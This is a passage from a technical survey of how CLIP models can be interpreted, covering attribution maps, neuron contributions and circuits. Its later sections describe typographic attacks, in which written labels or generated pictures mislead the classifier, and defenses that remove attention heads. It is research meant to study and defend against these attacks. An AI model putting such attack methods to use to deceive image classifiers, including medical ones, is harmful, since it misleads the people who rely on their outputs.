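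In the actual network, the attention weight would take the place of $\lambda_i$. Zhao and colleagues found that these weights are concentrated on very few patches, so they use the matching scores from before that concentration, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. They also treat the layer as if it had one head, because multiple heads highlighted some of the object's surroundings. These changes make the maps clearer but less exact, because the values no longer add up to the similarity and the surroundings may have been part of what CLIP used.

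To test whether the highlighted pixels matter to CLIP, Zhao and colleagues deleted pixels from ImageNet pictures in the order given by each map, 0.5% at a time for 100 steps. In a second test, they inserted pixels in the same order. If a map ranks the important pixels first, accuracy should fall quickly with deletion and rise quickly with insertion. The table gives average accuracy over the steps, and two measures of agreement with object outlines on a separate set of 12,419 pictures. CLIPSurgery and MaskCLIP are earlier methods that compare patch features with the text.

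| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Highest point on the object | Overlap with the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 24.6% | 38.4% | 89.0% | 28.7% |
| CLIPSurgery | 31.2% | 38.3% | 57.6% | 34.7% |
| MaskCLIP | 28.5% | 33.4% | 40.4% | 24.8% |
| Attention weights | 38.3% | 24.9% | 12.2% | 0.1% |

CLIPSurgery has the best overlap with the object, but its deletion result is worse than MaskCLIP's. A map can therefore trace an object well without ranking the pixels by their importance to the model. Deletion is also an imperfect test, because a picture with missing pixels is unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may distort the model's output. The comparison doesn't include Gandelsman and colleagues' contribution maps, so it can't show which of the two methods is more faithful.

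Zhao and colleagues also asked 34 people to guess which of two captions CLIP would match more strongly to a picture. They guessed correctly 67.6% of the time without the maps and 80.0% with them. But everyone answered the questions without maps first, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

### Crediting pairs of patches and words

A map for a whole caption combines the effects of all its words. One could make a map for "ball" alone, but "ball" has a different embedding from the caption "a dog beside a ball". Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, keep the full caption and divide the similarity among pairs of one patch and one word. In an invented example, the result might be:

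| | "dog" | "ball" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog patch | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| Ball patch | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

An ordinary heat map shows only the last column. The pairs also show that the dog patch counts against the word "ball".

The method compares the image $a$ and caption $b$ with two uninformative references, a black image $r_a$ and a text of padding tokens $r_b$. It gradually changes each reference into the real input and averages the encoder's derivatives along the way, usually over 50 steps. If $J^a$ and $J^b$ are these averages for the two encoders, the credit for image feature $i$ and text feature $j$ is

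$$A_{ij} = (a-r_a)_i\Big(\sum_k J^a_{ki}J^b_{kj}\Big)(b-r_b)_j$$

where $k$ runs over the dimensions of the shared space. Adding up the features that belong to one patch and one word gives an entry like those in the table. Apart from numerical error, all the entries together sum to

$$S(a,b)-S(r_a,b)-S(a,r_b)+S(r_a,r_b)$$

This is close to the similarity $S(a,b)$ only if the other three terms are close to zero.

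In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, the patch with the most credit for an object's name was inside the object's box in 79.0% of COCO cases. A simpler gradient method scored 54.6%, and multiplying the final patch and word vectors directly scored 21.4%. The OpenCLIP model of the same size scored 63.3%, or 83.2% after further training on COCO captions.

Moeller and colleagues also examined pictures containing two different objects named in the caption. The credit between an object and its own name was positive in 97.1% of cases, while the credit between an object and the other object's name was negative in 65.6%. So a mismatch often lowers the caption's score, even though CLIP's training never matches individual words to regions. CLIP does worse with objects that usually appear together. About half of the clear failures came from scenes such as bathrooms and baseball fields, where the credit spread to related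 objects.

Moeller and colleagues usually apply the method to the encoders' second-to-last internal states, because going back to the raw inputs takes a great deal of computation. Like a contribution map, the method therefore credits tokens that already contain information from other tokens.

### When one concept's map contains another's

A map for "cat" may highlight a dog when there is no cat in the picture. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, trace this to the angles between text embeddings. If the embeddings of "dog" and "cat" have length 1 and the angle between them is $\theta$, then

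$$\mathbf{a}_{\text{cat}} = \cos\theta\;\mathbf{a}_{\text{dog}} + \mathbf{a}_{\perp}$$

where $\mathbf{a}_{\perp}$ is the part of "cat" at right angles to "dog". When a map is linear in the text embedding, as a contribution map is, the map splits in the same way:

$$H(\text{cat}) = \cos\theta\;H(\text{dog}) + H(\perp)$$

The cat map therefore contains a scaled copy of the dog map. Across all pairs of ImageNet class names, the cosine averaged 0.59 and never fell below 0.09. But the copy may not be visible, because the second term can cancel it. Subtracting the average class map, as Gandelsman and colleagues do, should also remove much of what all the class names share.

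Bilgiç and colleagues' method, Orthogonal Semantic Projection, removes the overlap before making the map. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, lists 40 concepts that look like the target, often appear with it, or are broader or narrower versions of it. The method drops concepts whose embeddings are too close to the target's. It then uses orthogonal matching pursuit to rebuild the target's embedding from some of the remaining concepts' embeddings, and keeps only the part that could not be rebuilt. If "cat" is (0.6, 0.8) and "dog" is (1, 0), this leaves (0, 0.8), rescaled to (0, 1). A patch that contributes (0.5, 0), which is purely "dog", scores 0.30 on the original cat map and 0 on the new one.

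Bilgiç and colleagues tested the method on the same 4,276 pictures, using the names of both present and absent objects. The table gives results for CLIP with four kinds of map. For absent objects, a lower overlap with the annotated object is better. The last column shows how well the maps separate present from absent objects (50% is chance).

| Kind of map | Overlap, object present | Overlap, object absent | Separation |
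|---|---|---|---|
| LeGrad | 58.7% → 61.3% | 40.9% → 40.7% | 79.6% → 80.6% |
| CheferCAM | 48.7% → 51.3% | 44.9% → 43.0% | 77.6% → 80.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 44.7% → 51.4% | 33.8% → 34.2% | 65.4% → 71.8% |
| AttentionCAM | 40.1% → 48.0% | 33.3% → 36.6% | 52.7% → 67.7% |

Separation improved for every kind of map, but mainly because the maps for present objects got better. The maps for absent objects clearly improved only with CheferCAM and got worse with AttentionCAM. In a separate study with 200 people, the concept behind a map was also easier to identify after the change.

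The changed map is better for finding cats, but it leaves out part of the reason for CLIP's score. CLIP compares the picture with the full embedding of "cat", including the part it shares with the embedding of "dog". If a dog raises the picture's similarity to "cat", a map that highlights the dog is an accurate account of that similarity.

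## What individual neurons contribute

MLP neurons produce much of the information that attention heads move between tokens. If each neuron stood for one concept, a list of neurons would be an inventory of the concepts CLIP represents. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI began compiling a similar list for one of the convolutional CLIP models.

### Neurons in the convolutional model

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied RN50x4, an enlarged ResNet-50. A neuron in this network is a channel, meaning one learned filter applied at every position of the image. To find out what a neuron responds to, the researchers used feature visualization, which adjusts an image's pixels step by step to excite the neuron as strongly as possible. They also collected the real images in a dataset that excite it most.

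Most neurons are readily interpretable, according to OpenAI's summary of the work. The best-known example responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider", and Spider-Man, whether in costume or drawn. Goh and colleagues call such neurons multimodal, after neurons in the human brain that respond to a photograph, a sketch and the written name of the same famous person. Other neurons respond to geographical regions, famous people, art styles or facial expressions, and at least three appear to count. Some neurons for complex emotions could be broken down into simpler emotions.

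Some CLIP neurons encoded harmful associations. A "Middle East" neuron also responded to terrorism, an "immigration" neuron responded to Latin America, and a third neuron responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. OpenAI expected such associations to persist whether people used the model as it was or trained it further.

CLIP could often recognize that a photograph came from San Francisco, and sometimes name the neighborhood, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. It also didn't seem to represent the city by combining neurons for concepts such as "California" and "city". The researchers suspected that it encodes San Francisco as a direction across many neurons, or in some more complicated shape. The evidence is anecdotal, since it comes from their own photographs, but it suggests that even a complete list of neurons would leave out concepts that CLIP can recognize.

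The names also describe only a neuron's strongest responses. Goh and colleagues found that some neurons respond to different things at medium activation than at high activation, and that the negative values, which the network discards, are often interpretable too. Neither tool measures what a neuron adds to the embedding.

### Why removing a neuron reveals little

The obvious measures of a neuron's contribution don't work well in a vision transformer such as OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each. Gandelsman and colleagues (2024) note that the MLPs' direct effects are nearly the same for every picture. Ablating a neuron and rerunning the network is also uninformative, because other neurons often encode the same concept and compensate for the loss, an effect called self-repair.

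Suppose two neurons both detect snow, and a later layer responds fully if either is active. Removing either one changes nothing, so each looks useless when tested alone, but removing both would delete the concept.

Much of the evidence for self-repair comes from language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) removed the output of one layer and measured how the direct effects of later layers changed. Later attention layers made up for part of the loss, and MLPs that normally cancel some of the earlier layers' output cancelled less of it. For removals at layer 23 of 32, compensation explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' changes.

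*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the capacity to compensate is already present in the intact model and that ablation only exposes it, as in the snow example. On this view, "repair" is a misleading word because it suggests that the network reacts to damage. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) measured a similar effect in a vision model that combines attention with another type of layer. It compared ablations with meaningless disturbances of the same size and found that the compensation depends on the content of the removed block, not on the size of the disturbance.

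### The second-order effect

To measure a neuron's contribution without this compensation, Gandelsman and colleagues follow its output through later attention heads to the embedding. If neuron $n$ in layer $l$ has activation $p_i^{l,n}$ on token $i$ and output vector $w^{l,n}$, it adds

$$e_i^{l,n} = p_i^{l,n}\,w^{l,n}$$

to that token. A later head multiplies this vector by its value-output matrix and by its attention weight for the token, and adds the result to the class token. Projecting the result into the shared space and summing over all tokens and later heads gives the second-order effect:

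$$\phi_n^l(I) = \sum_{l'>l}\;\sum_{h,\,i}\big(\alpha_i^{l',h}\,p_i^{l,n}\big)\,\big(P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}\big)$$

The first bracket is a number that depends on the picture. The second is a vector that depends only on the weights, so each neuron has one fixed vector per later head. (Layer normalization adds further terms, which Gandelsman and colleagues include in their experiments.)

In a made-up example, a neuron is active on one patch, and two later heads read its output. The neuron's fixed vector is (0.6, 0.2) through head A and (0, 0.5) through head B.

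| Picture | Activation | Attention, head A | Attention, head B | Second-order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | (0.60, 0.30) |
| Second | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | (0.18, 0.21) |

The neuron is more active in the second picture but contributes less than half as much, because head A hardly attends to the patch. The pictures that activate a neuron most can therefore differ from those where it contributes most. The direction of the contribution also changes, because head B supplies a larger share of it.

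### How the effects behave in ViT-B/32

Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated one layer at a time, replacing the second-order effects of all its neurons with their averages over about 5,000 ImageNet images. Zero-shot accuracy fell most for layers 8 to 10, counting from zero. The earlier figures of 29.6% for second-order effects and 52.3% for indirect effects come from layer 9.

A typical neuron appears to have a significant effect on less than 2% of images. Ablating a neuron's effect only on the images where it was small hardly changed accuracy, while ablating it only on the 100 images where it was largest caused a clear drop.

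They also found that a neuron writes mostly along one direction. They took the first principal component of its largest effects, $r_n^l$, and replaced every effect with

$$\phi_n^l(I) \approx x_n^l(I)\,r_n^l + b_n^l$$

where $x_n^l(I)$ is a number for each picture and $b_n^l$ is the neuron's average effect. Doing this for a whole layer at once barely lowered accuracy. In layer 9, the first component explained 48.2% of the variance in second-order effects, but only 11.0% in indirect effects.

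Part of that gap follows from the definition. Only two attention layers, with 12 heads each, come after layer 9, so apart from the normalization terms, a neuron's second-order effect is a mixture of 24 fixed vectors, while an indirect effect can vary along all 512 dimensions of this model's shared space. The 48.2% figure also means that the approximation discards a good deal that ImageNet accuracy doesn't reflect, perhaps because errors from thousands of neurons partly cancel.

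A single direction describes neurons less well in the convolutional models. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* applied the same replacement to RN50x16, where neurons in the last convolutional layer reach the embedding through a single attention layer. Using one direction per neuron lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 66.9%, and using four gave 70.0%. Using one direction for each pair of a neuron and a head kept accuracy at 70.7%. The paper's formula guarantees this last result, because a pair can only scale one fixed row of the head's matrix, though the paper presents it as an empirical finding.

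These neuron-head pairs differ in importance and sometimes in meaning. Keeping the strongest 20% of pairs and mean-ablating the rest reduced accuracy by about 5%. Neuron 624 contributes most to pictures of butterflies, while its pairing with head 21 contributes most to pictures of clothing with butterflies on it.

### Describing a neuron in words

Because $r_n^l$ lies in the shared space, Gandelsman and colleagues could rebuild it from text embeddings:

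$$r_n^l \approx \sum_{j}\gamma_j^{l,n}\,M_{\text{text}}(t_j)$$

They chose the texts with orthogonal matching pursuit and allowed negative weights. A text with a negative weight describes what the neuron pushes the embedding away from. One pool of candidate texts held the 30,000 most common English words, and another held about 28,000 ChatGPT-written descriptions of ImageNet classes. The table gives examples from layer 9, with a minus sign marking negative weights.

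| Neuron | One of its top class descriptions | Top four common words |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | "Picture with falling snowflakes" | "snowy", "frost", "closings", "advent" |
| 391 | "Image with a traditional wooden sled" | "woodworking", −"swelling", "cedar", "heirloom" |
| 2914 | "Photo that features a stretch limousine" | "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus", "cabriolet" |
| 2002 | "Photo taken in a train yard" | −"genres", "governance", "gravel", "conserve" |

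The pictures with the largest effects for neuron 2914 show both cars and boats. Gandelsman and colleagues take this as evidence that the neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated concepts, but the pictures could also share a broad theme, such as luxury or vehicles. The top 50 pictures for each neuron make the mixture clearer because they include concepts missing from the top four texts.

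With 128 texts per neuron, the rebuilt directions gave nearly the original accuracy. This is weak evidence that the top few words are good names, because a sum of 128 vectors chosen from tens of thousands can approximate many directions in a 512-dimensional space, and the comparison didn't include a pool of random vectors. Words can also miss distinctions that are obvious in the pictures. For the butterfly-clothing pair in the convolutional model, the top texts were "butterfly", with a positive weight, and "roses" and "grizzlies", with negative weights. The pair's direction was much closer to "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing".

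The texts seem useful in combination. For a few pictures, Gandelsman and colleagues selected the neurons with unusually large effects and added up their texts, weighted by the size of each effect. The top words matched the objects and places shown. The top word for each picture came from the lists of only one or two neurons, which is surprising if many neurons encode the same concept. Neurons with overlapping roles may receive different words.

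### Testing the descriptions with generated pictures

If a neuron writes both "yacht" and "cabriolet", adding a yacht to a picture should make CLIP slightly more likely to see a car. Gandelsman and colleagues used this idea to test the descriptions. To make CLIP mistake a dog for a deer, for example, they proceeded as follows:

1. Subtract the text embedding of "dog" from that of "deer" to get a direction $v$, and find the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions align most strongly with it, positively or negatively.
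2. Score every word $j$ in the pool by $\sum_n \gamma_j^{l,n}\,(v\cdot r_n^l)$, which is high if important neurons give it a large weight in the right direction.
3. Give the 25 best words to a language model, excluding synonyms of "deer", and ask for picture descriptions that mention a dog and as many of these words as possible.
4. Generate 100 pictures from ten of the descriptions, and remove by hand any that contain a deer or lack a dog.

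CLIP then chose between the two class names. The table gives the number of generated pictures per 100 that deceived CLIP, averaged over three runs. The "nearest words" comparison uses the words whose embeddings lie closest to $v$ instead of using the neurons.

| True class → intended mistake | Random neurons | Indirect effects | Nearest words | Second-order effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
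| Bird → frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship → automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| Ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Horse → automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |

This is better evidence for the descriptions than reconstruction accuracy, because it predicts CLIP's mistakes on new pictures. Random neurons also produce cluttered scenes with odd objects, so clutter alone can't explain the result. But the method rarely succeeds. The success rate stayed in single digits for every pair except dog and deer, and for bird and frog the difference from the nearest words is within the variation between runs. Failures don't necessarily count against the descriptions, since the language model may leave out the relevant words or the image generator may not draw what they describe.

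### Locating objects with neurons

A neuron's activations on the patches also form a map of the picture. To locate an object, Gandelsman and colleagues averaged the maps of the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions had the largest dot products with the class name, ignoring sign. They marked everything above a threshold as the object. On ImageNet pictures with annotated outlines, this gave a mean overlap of 59.0% and a pixel accuracy of 78.1%, compared with 58.1% and 76.5% for patch contributions. This small gain may arise because, in the examples, patch contributions tend to highlight the most distinctive parts of an object, while the neuron maps cover more of the whole.

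For the convolutional RN50x16, *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* multiplied neuron maps by head maps and tested the combined maps on PASCAL Context, where images contain many classes. Their mean overlap was 26.2%, against 24.7% for the head maps alone, 16.5% for the neuron maps alone and 22.8% for MaskCLIP. The best method for vision transformers reaches 40.1% on this dataset.

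### Neurons that redirect attention

The second-order effect holds the attention weights fixed, so it leaves out a neuron's influence on which patches later heads attend to. Gandelsman and colleagues left this influence for future work. The neurons responsible for the high-norm patches in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 are a clear example of it. Jiang and colleagues found them by averaging each neuron's activation at the positions of these patches and keeping the ten neurons with the highest averages.

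Moving the activity of these neurons to a randomly chosen patch also moved the high norm there, along with the class token's strongest attention in the last layer. Choosing several patches could even produce a heart-shaped arrangement of high-norm patches. Moving the activity of random neurons had little effect. A handful of neurons can thus control where the class token attends, although the second-order formula doesn't capture this influence. However, these neurons don't seem to encode a visual concept, and the experiment doesn't show whether a neuron for "dog" also directs attention towards dogs.

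### From neurons to circuits

Gandelsman and colleagues also left out the effects of neurons on one another. Tracing these effects through the original MLPs is difficult because it involves so many polysemantic neurons. Two studies from 2026 instead use transcoders, small networks that take an MLP's input and approximate its output with a few active features from a large learned dictionary.

In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) tested whether transcoders imitate the real MLPs well enough to replace them. Their cross-layer transcoder rebuilds each MLP's output from features in that layer and all earlier ones. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, with the MLPs in every layer replaced.

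| Tokens with imitated MLPs | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.42% | 84.34% |
| Class token only | 80.86% | 84.02% |
| Patches only | 68.74% | 81.40% |
| All | 68.90% | 80.94% |

The class-token result is a weak test of the transcoders, because what the MLPs add to the class token has little effect on accuracy. Replacing the MLPs on the patches is a harder test, since late heads get most of their information from there, and in ViT-B/32 it lowers accuracy by more than 11 points. When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the MLPs on all tokens but only in the last five layers, accuracy stayed at 80.44%, so the errors build up mainly when the early layers are replaced too. The transcoders don't model attention, so they can't be used to explain how information moves between patches.

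Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, used a separate transcoder for each layer of an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 to ask how the model recognizes abstract concepts such as "angry". They collected about 270,000 icons for 1,355 such concepts. For 3,000 of these icons, they traced the score of the correct word back through the features, giving the link from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ the strength

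$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}$$

where $a$ is a feature's activation. This estimates how much of $t$'s activation comes from $s$. A chain of strong links is called a circuit. In a typical one, features for colors and shapes lead to features for concrete things, such as fire or a face, and these lead to "angry".

To test whether the circuits contribute to the prediction, Ding and colleagues added noise to the features on the strongest paths. Strong noise on features carrying half of the traced flow reduced the probability of the correct word to about a seventh of its original value. The same noise on random features had a far smaller effect.

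The evidence that the features stand for concrete concepts is weaker. Human annotators found a specific relation to the abstract concept in 74.6% of the strong links whose type they could agree on, compared with 22.9% when the concepts were mismatched. But GPT-5-nano compiled the vocabulary of feature names from icons of that same concept, and a feature could only receive names of things present in the icon. A feature in an "angry" circuit was therefore likely to get a name related to anger, whatever it responded to elsewhere. Icons also rely on conventional symbols, so the results may differ for photographs.

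*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) compares circuits built from neurons with circuits built from the features of sparse autoencoders, another kind of learned dictionary. Its "neurons" appear to be single coordinates of the residual stream, not hidden units of an MLP. In CLIP's ViT-B/16, the feature circuits recovered 82.3% of the score for the correct class, averaged over circuit sizes. The neuron circuits recovered 32.4%, only slightly more than the 25.0% recovered by random circuits. In every layer, people also rated the features easier to interpret than the neurons.

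However, learned dictionaries only approximate the network. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) avoids this error by splitting a polysemantic neuron into several units that add up exactly to the original. The method groups the inputs that excite the neuron most by which units in the previous layer were responsible, then gives each group its own share of the neuron's incoming weights. In DINOv2, it split one neuron that responded to unrelated pictures into units that responded to more coherent sets of pictures.

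## How words written in a picture reach the embedding

CLIP can classify a photograph of an apple as an iPad if the apple has a paper label reading "iPad". OpenAI described this weakness in 2021 and called such misleading labels typographic attacks. The researchers also got the model to classify a dog as a piggy bank by exciting a neuron that responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". *Not What You Asked For* cites a benchmark called SCAM, in which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average.

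Written text is an unusually easy concept to trace through the network because researchers can add it to any picture, know which patches contain it, and can tell from the model's answer whether it reached the embedding.

The attack works because a picture of a word and a picture of the thing it names push the embedding in similar directions. In an invented example, the fruit adds 0.24 along "apple" and 0.05 along "iPad", while the label adds 0.02 and 0.25. The totals are 0.26 for "apple" and 0.30 for "iPad", so the picture matches "iPad" better. CLIP's training does little to separate an object from its written name, since either can help match a picture to its caption. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, suggest that the confusion arises because products and signs in the training pictures often carry the name of the thing shown.

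They tested the overlap in OpenAI's ViT-B/32 without using the text encoder. In place of each class name, they gave the image encoder a picture of the name printed on a white background, then matched photographs to these pictures. This method correctly classified 15.6% of photographs on Places365, a dataset of scenes, and 10.6% on ImageNet. Both figures are far above chance, which is below 0.3%, but text embeddings of the names reached 37.3% and 56.7% respectively, so the overlap is only partial.

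CLIP can also read meaningless strings. Given a picture of a random string of letters, it picked the right string out of 20,000 candidates 61.8% of the time, compared with 76.4% for real words. So at least part of its reading ability must be independent of what words mean.

### Separating writing from objects in the finished embedding

If spelling and visual content occupy different directions, a linear map should be able to keep one and discard the other. Materzyńska and colleagues trained two such maps on photographs with and without added words. The "forget to spell" map moves the embedding of a photograph with a word on it towards that of the same photograph without the word, and away from that of the word itself. The "learn to spell" map does the reverse. A penalty, $\|I - WW^{\top}\|$, keeps the rows of the map $W$ close to perpendicular and of length 1, so that $W$ mostly selects directions,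 with little stretching.

| Measurement | Original CLIP | "Forget to spell" | "Learn to spell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions kept | 512 | 256 | 64 |
| ImageNet | 56.7% | 50.4% | 0.2% |
| ImageNet with added words | 33.0% | 40.6% | 0.1% |
| Matching pictures of real words to text | 76.3% | 1.4% | 91.9% |

On 180 photographs of objects with handwritten labels, the "forget to spell" map raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2%. The "learn to spell" map recognizes words better than the full embedding does, even with only an eighth of the dimensions, and retains almost nothing about objects. On IIIT5K, a set of words cropped from real photographs, the 64-dimensional version lost only about two to five points.

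Removing information about written words from the embedding lowers accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by six points. This may be because the method discards half the dimensions, some of which carried visual information, or because writing and objects share some directions. Without the penalty term, ImageNet accuracy fell to 12.9%.

### Finding heads by where they look

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied how written words reach the embedding in five OpenCLIP models. They drew a wrong class name on each picture and trained linear classifiers on the class token at every layer to predict either the object or the word. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half. By the last layer, the classifiers identified the word more than 99% of the time. Attention layers usually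 raised accuracy for both the object and the word, while MLPs tended to lower it.

The search therefore concentrated on attention heads. Hufe and colleagues added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and scored each head by the share of the class token's attention to patches that falls on the text:

$$T = \sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{text}}\alpha_i(x)}{\sum_{i\geq 1}\alpha_i(x)}$$

Here $x$ runs over the photographs, and $\alpha_i(x)$ is the head's attention weight for patch $i$. Since the text was always in the same place, a head that simply favors the bottom of every picture would also score well. A second step guards against this:

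1. Take the heads in order of their score, and set the next head's output to the class token to zero, along with those already chosen.
2. Skip the head if accuracy on pictures with misleading text doesn't improve.
3. Otherwise keep it on the list, as long as accuracy on ordinary pictures falls by less than one point.
4. Stop when a head breaks that limit or after ten skips in a row.

The table shows results on ImageNet-100 and on IIIT5K, where the model picks each word from a short list. The last column gives accuracy on the misleading pictures after a text detector finds the writing and blurs it, with no change to the model.

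| Model | Heads removed | Misleading text | Ordinary pictures | Reading words | Blurring instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 46.9% → 66.8% | 74.4% → 75.0% | 55.5% → 25.0% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 29 | 51.9% → 72.2% | 79.8% → 79.5% | 65.8% → 35.5% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 24 | 54.1% → 75.3% | 83.7% → 83.4% | 63.5% → 51.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 29 | 46.7% → 68.8% | 83.2% → 82.6% | 65.1% → 51.4% | 79.6% |
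| ViT-bigG | 26 | 61.9% → 78.6% | 85.1% → 84.7% | 74.8% → 54.5% | 80.8% |

Removing at most a few dozen heads recovers much of the lost accuracy. Blurring the text is a simple defense that recovers more in every model, but it requires running a text detector on every picture. Removing heads also worked on a model for diagnosing skin lesions. Misleading labels had reduced its accuracy on a melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing the heads brought it back to 81.4%.

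Hufe and colleagues also weakened the attack by moving attention in the chosen heads from the patches to the class token itself, and strengthened it by moving attention back to the patches. The highest-scoring head in ViT-B seems to make a similar shift on its own, because it attends more to patches when a picture contains text. It also responded strongly to some ordinary ImageNet pictures, which turned out to contain watermarks or copyright tags.

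### Scoring what heads copy

A head can attend to a text patch and copy something other than the writing. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, therefore take into account the content of the patches as well as the attention. Let $v_i$ be the vector that a head can copy from token $i$, and $o = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$ its total output to the class token. For a direction $u$ inside the head, a small increase in the raw attention score $s_i$ changes the output along $u$ by

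$$\frac{\partial (o\cdot u)}{\partial s_i} = \alpha_i\,(v_i\cdot u - o\cdot u)$$

This is positive if token $i$ contains more of $u$ than the head's output does. The method sets negative values to zero and averages the rest separately over text patches and other patches. If the averages are 0.03 for text patches and 0.01 for other patches, the score for that direction is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75. The head's score is the mean over many pictures and random directions, with 16 directions for each dimension of the head.

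The head's score averages over all the random directions, including those that match no concept. For a random $u$, the average positive part is proportional to $\alpha_i\|v_i - o\|$, so the score roughly measures attention multiplied by how much a patch's content differs from the head's output. Liu and colleagues present the directions as a lottery in which some happen to match real concepts, but the score would work even if none did.

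The method searches the last 20% of layers and selects heads that score more than one standard deviation above their layer's average. In those heads, it makes the class token attend only to itself. The table shows how the threshold affects ViT-H/14 on RTA-100, a collection of 1,000 typographic attacks.

| Threshold (standard deviations) | Heads altered | Correct object | Answers with the written word | Ordinary pictures |
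|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change to the model | 0 | 53.4% | 42.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 4 | 66.5% | 27.1% | 83.9% |
| 1 | 15 | 76.3% | 15.4% | 83.3% |
| 0.5 | 24 | 75.9% | 14.0% | 83.2% |

Four heads are enough to raise accuracy by 13 points with no measurable loss on ordinary pictures, and going beyond 15 heads does not raise accuracy further.

The same group's follow-up, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), replaces the random directions with features from a learned dictionary for each head. It also chooses heads without adding any text, by giving each feature a Clarity Score, which is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the pictures that activate it most. A feature for Siamese cats scores high because its pictures look alike, while a feature for writing scores low because a product label, a book cover and a watermark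 have little in common besides text. The method selects heads whose average Clarity Score is more than one standard deviation below their layer's average.

The follow-up's method can also suppress a selected head only when its output is unusually large compared with its usual size on pictures without text. In ViT-bigG/14, this reduced the loss on ordinary pictures from 3.3 points to 0.4. The next table compares the methods' results, averaged over five OpenCLIP models. The second column gives results on ImageNet pictures to which an image editor added neon signs, billboards and other writing.

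| How the heads are chosen | RTA-100 | Edited ImageNet pictures | Ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heads altered | 55.1% | 57.7% | 81.5% |
| Attention and search, as originally reported | 68.5% | not tested | 81.0% |
| Attention and search, rerun with less data | 67.0% | 72.8% | 81.3% |
| Random directions | 71.7% | 77.0% | 81.0% |
| Dictionary features, attribution to text | 70.8% | 76.7% | 81.1% |
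| Dictionary features, Clarity Score | 69.9% | 75.3% | 80.5% |
| Clarity Score, suppressed only when needed | 67.7% | 74.8% | 81.4% |

The dictionary works no better than random directions for defense. The follow-up similarly found that a simple gradient score with no dictionary ranks heads about as well as its own attribution score. The dictionary does, however, provide features that people can inspect. Neither of the two 2026 papers measured how much the defense impairs reading, so the only figures for that come from Hufe and colleagues.

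As a control, the follow-up also removed random sets of late heads, drawing 20 sets for each model, each the same size as the set chosen by Clarity Score. The average change in accuracy on the edited pictures ranged from −5.1 to +7.9 points across models, but the best draws gained 12 to 17 points. Removing the chosen heads improved accuracy more than the best random draw in all five models, though in ViT-bigG/14 the gains were nearly equal, at 12.8 and 12.6 points. Random removal also reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures much more than removing the chosen heads did, with average losses of 4 to 12 points.

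### Do the methods find the same heads?

None of these studies checks its selection against TextSpan's text labels, and the examples they show don't settle whether the two agree. In the OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, the letter head that Gandelsman and colleagues identified is head 8 of layer 22. The two lexical features that the follow-up shows for this model both come from head 13 of layer 23, but these are only examples, so the follow-up may also have selected the letter head.

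The follow-up and TextSpan partly agree on which heads don't handle writing. The follow-up shows a feature from head 6 of layer 22 as a clear case of visual content, and TextSpan labels that head "Animals". The follow-up also doesn't select head 5 of layer 21, although "Artwork featuring typographic patterns" is on that head's TextSpan list. Single sentences about letters appear on the lists of at least three other heads in layers 20 and 21, so one such sentence is weak evidence that a head handles writing.

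The searches also cover different parts of the network. In ViT-B, the head with the highest attention score is in the middle of the network, at head 5 of layer 6, counting from zero. The two 2026 methods cover only the last part of the model, and their examples include heads 7 and 8 of layer 10. TextSpan was applied only to the last four layers of ViT-L. A middle head may bring writing into the class token early, for later layers to process, while a late head adds it almost directly to the embedding, so interrupting either stage could weaken the attack. Hufe and colleagues may also have missed some heads, because they give ViT-L a total of 288, which fits 12 heads per layer, but the model has 16 per layer. If their search covered only the first 12 heads in each layer, it could not have found head 13 of layer 23.

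The response to written words seems to be spread across several heads. In the follow-up, one late head of ViT-B/16 responded to the word "cauliflower" in one picture but missed "pot" in another. A second head located "pot" accurately but only partly covered "cauliflower".

### What removing the heads proves

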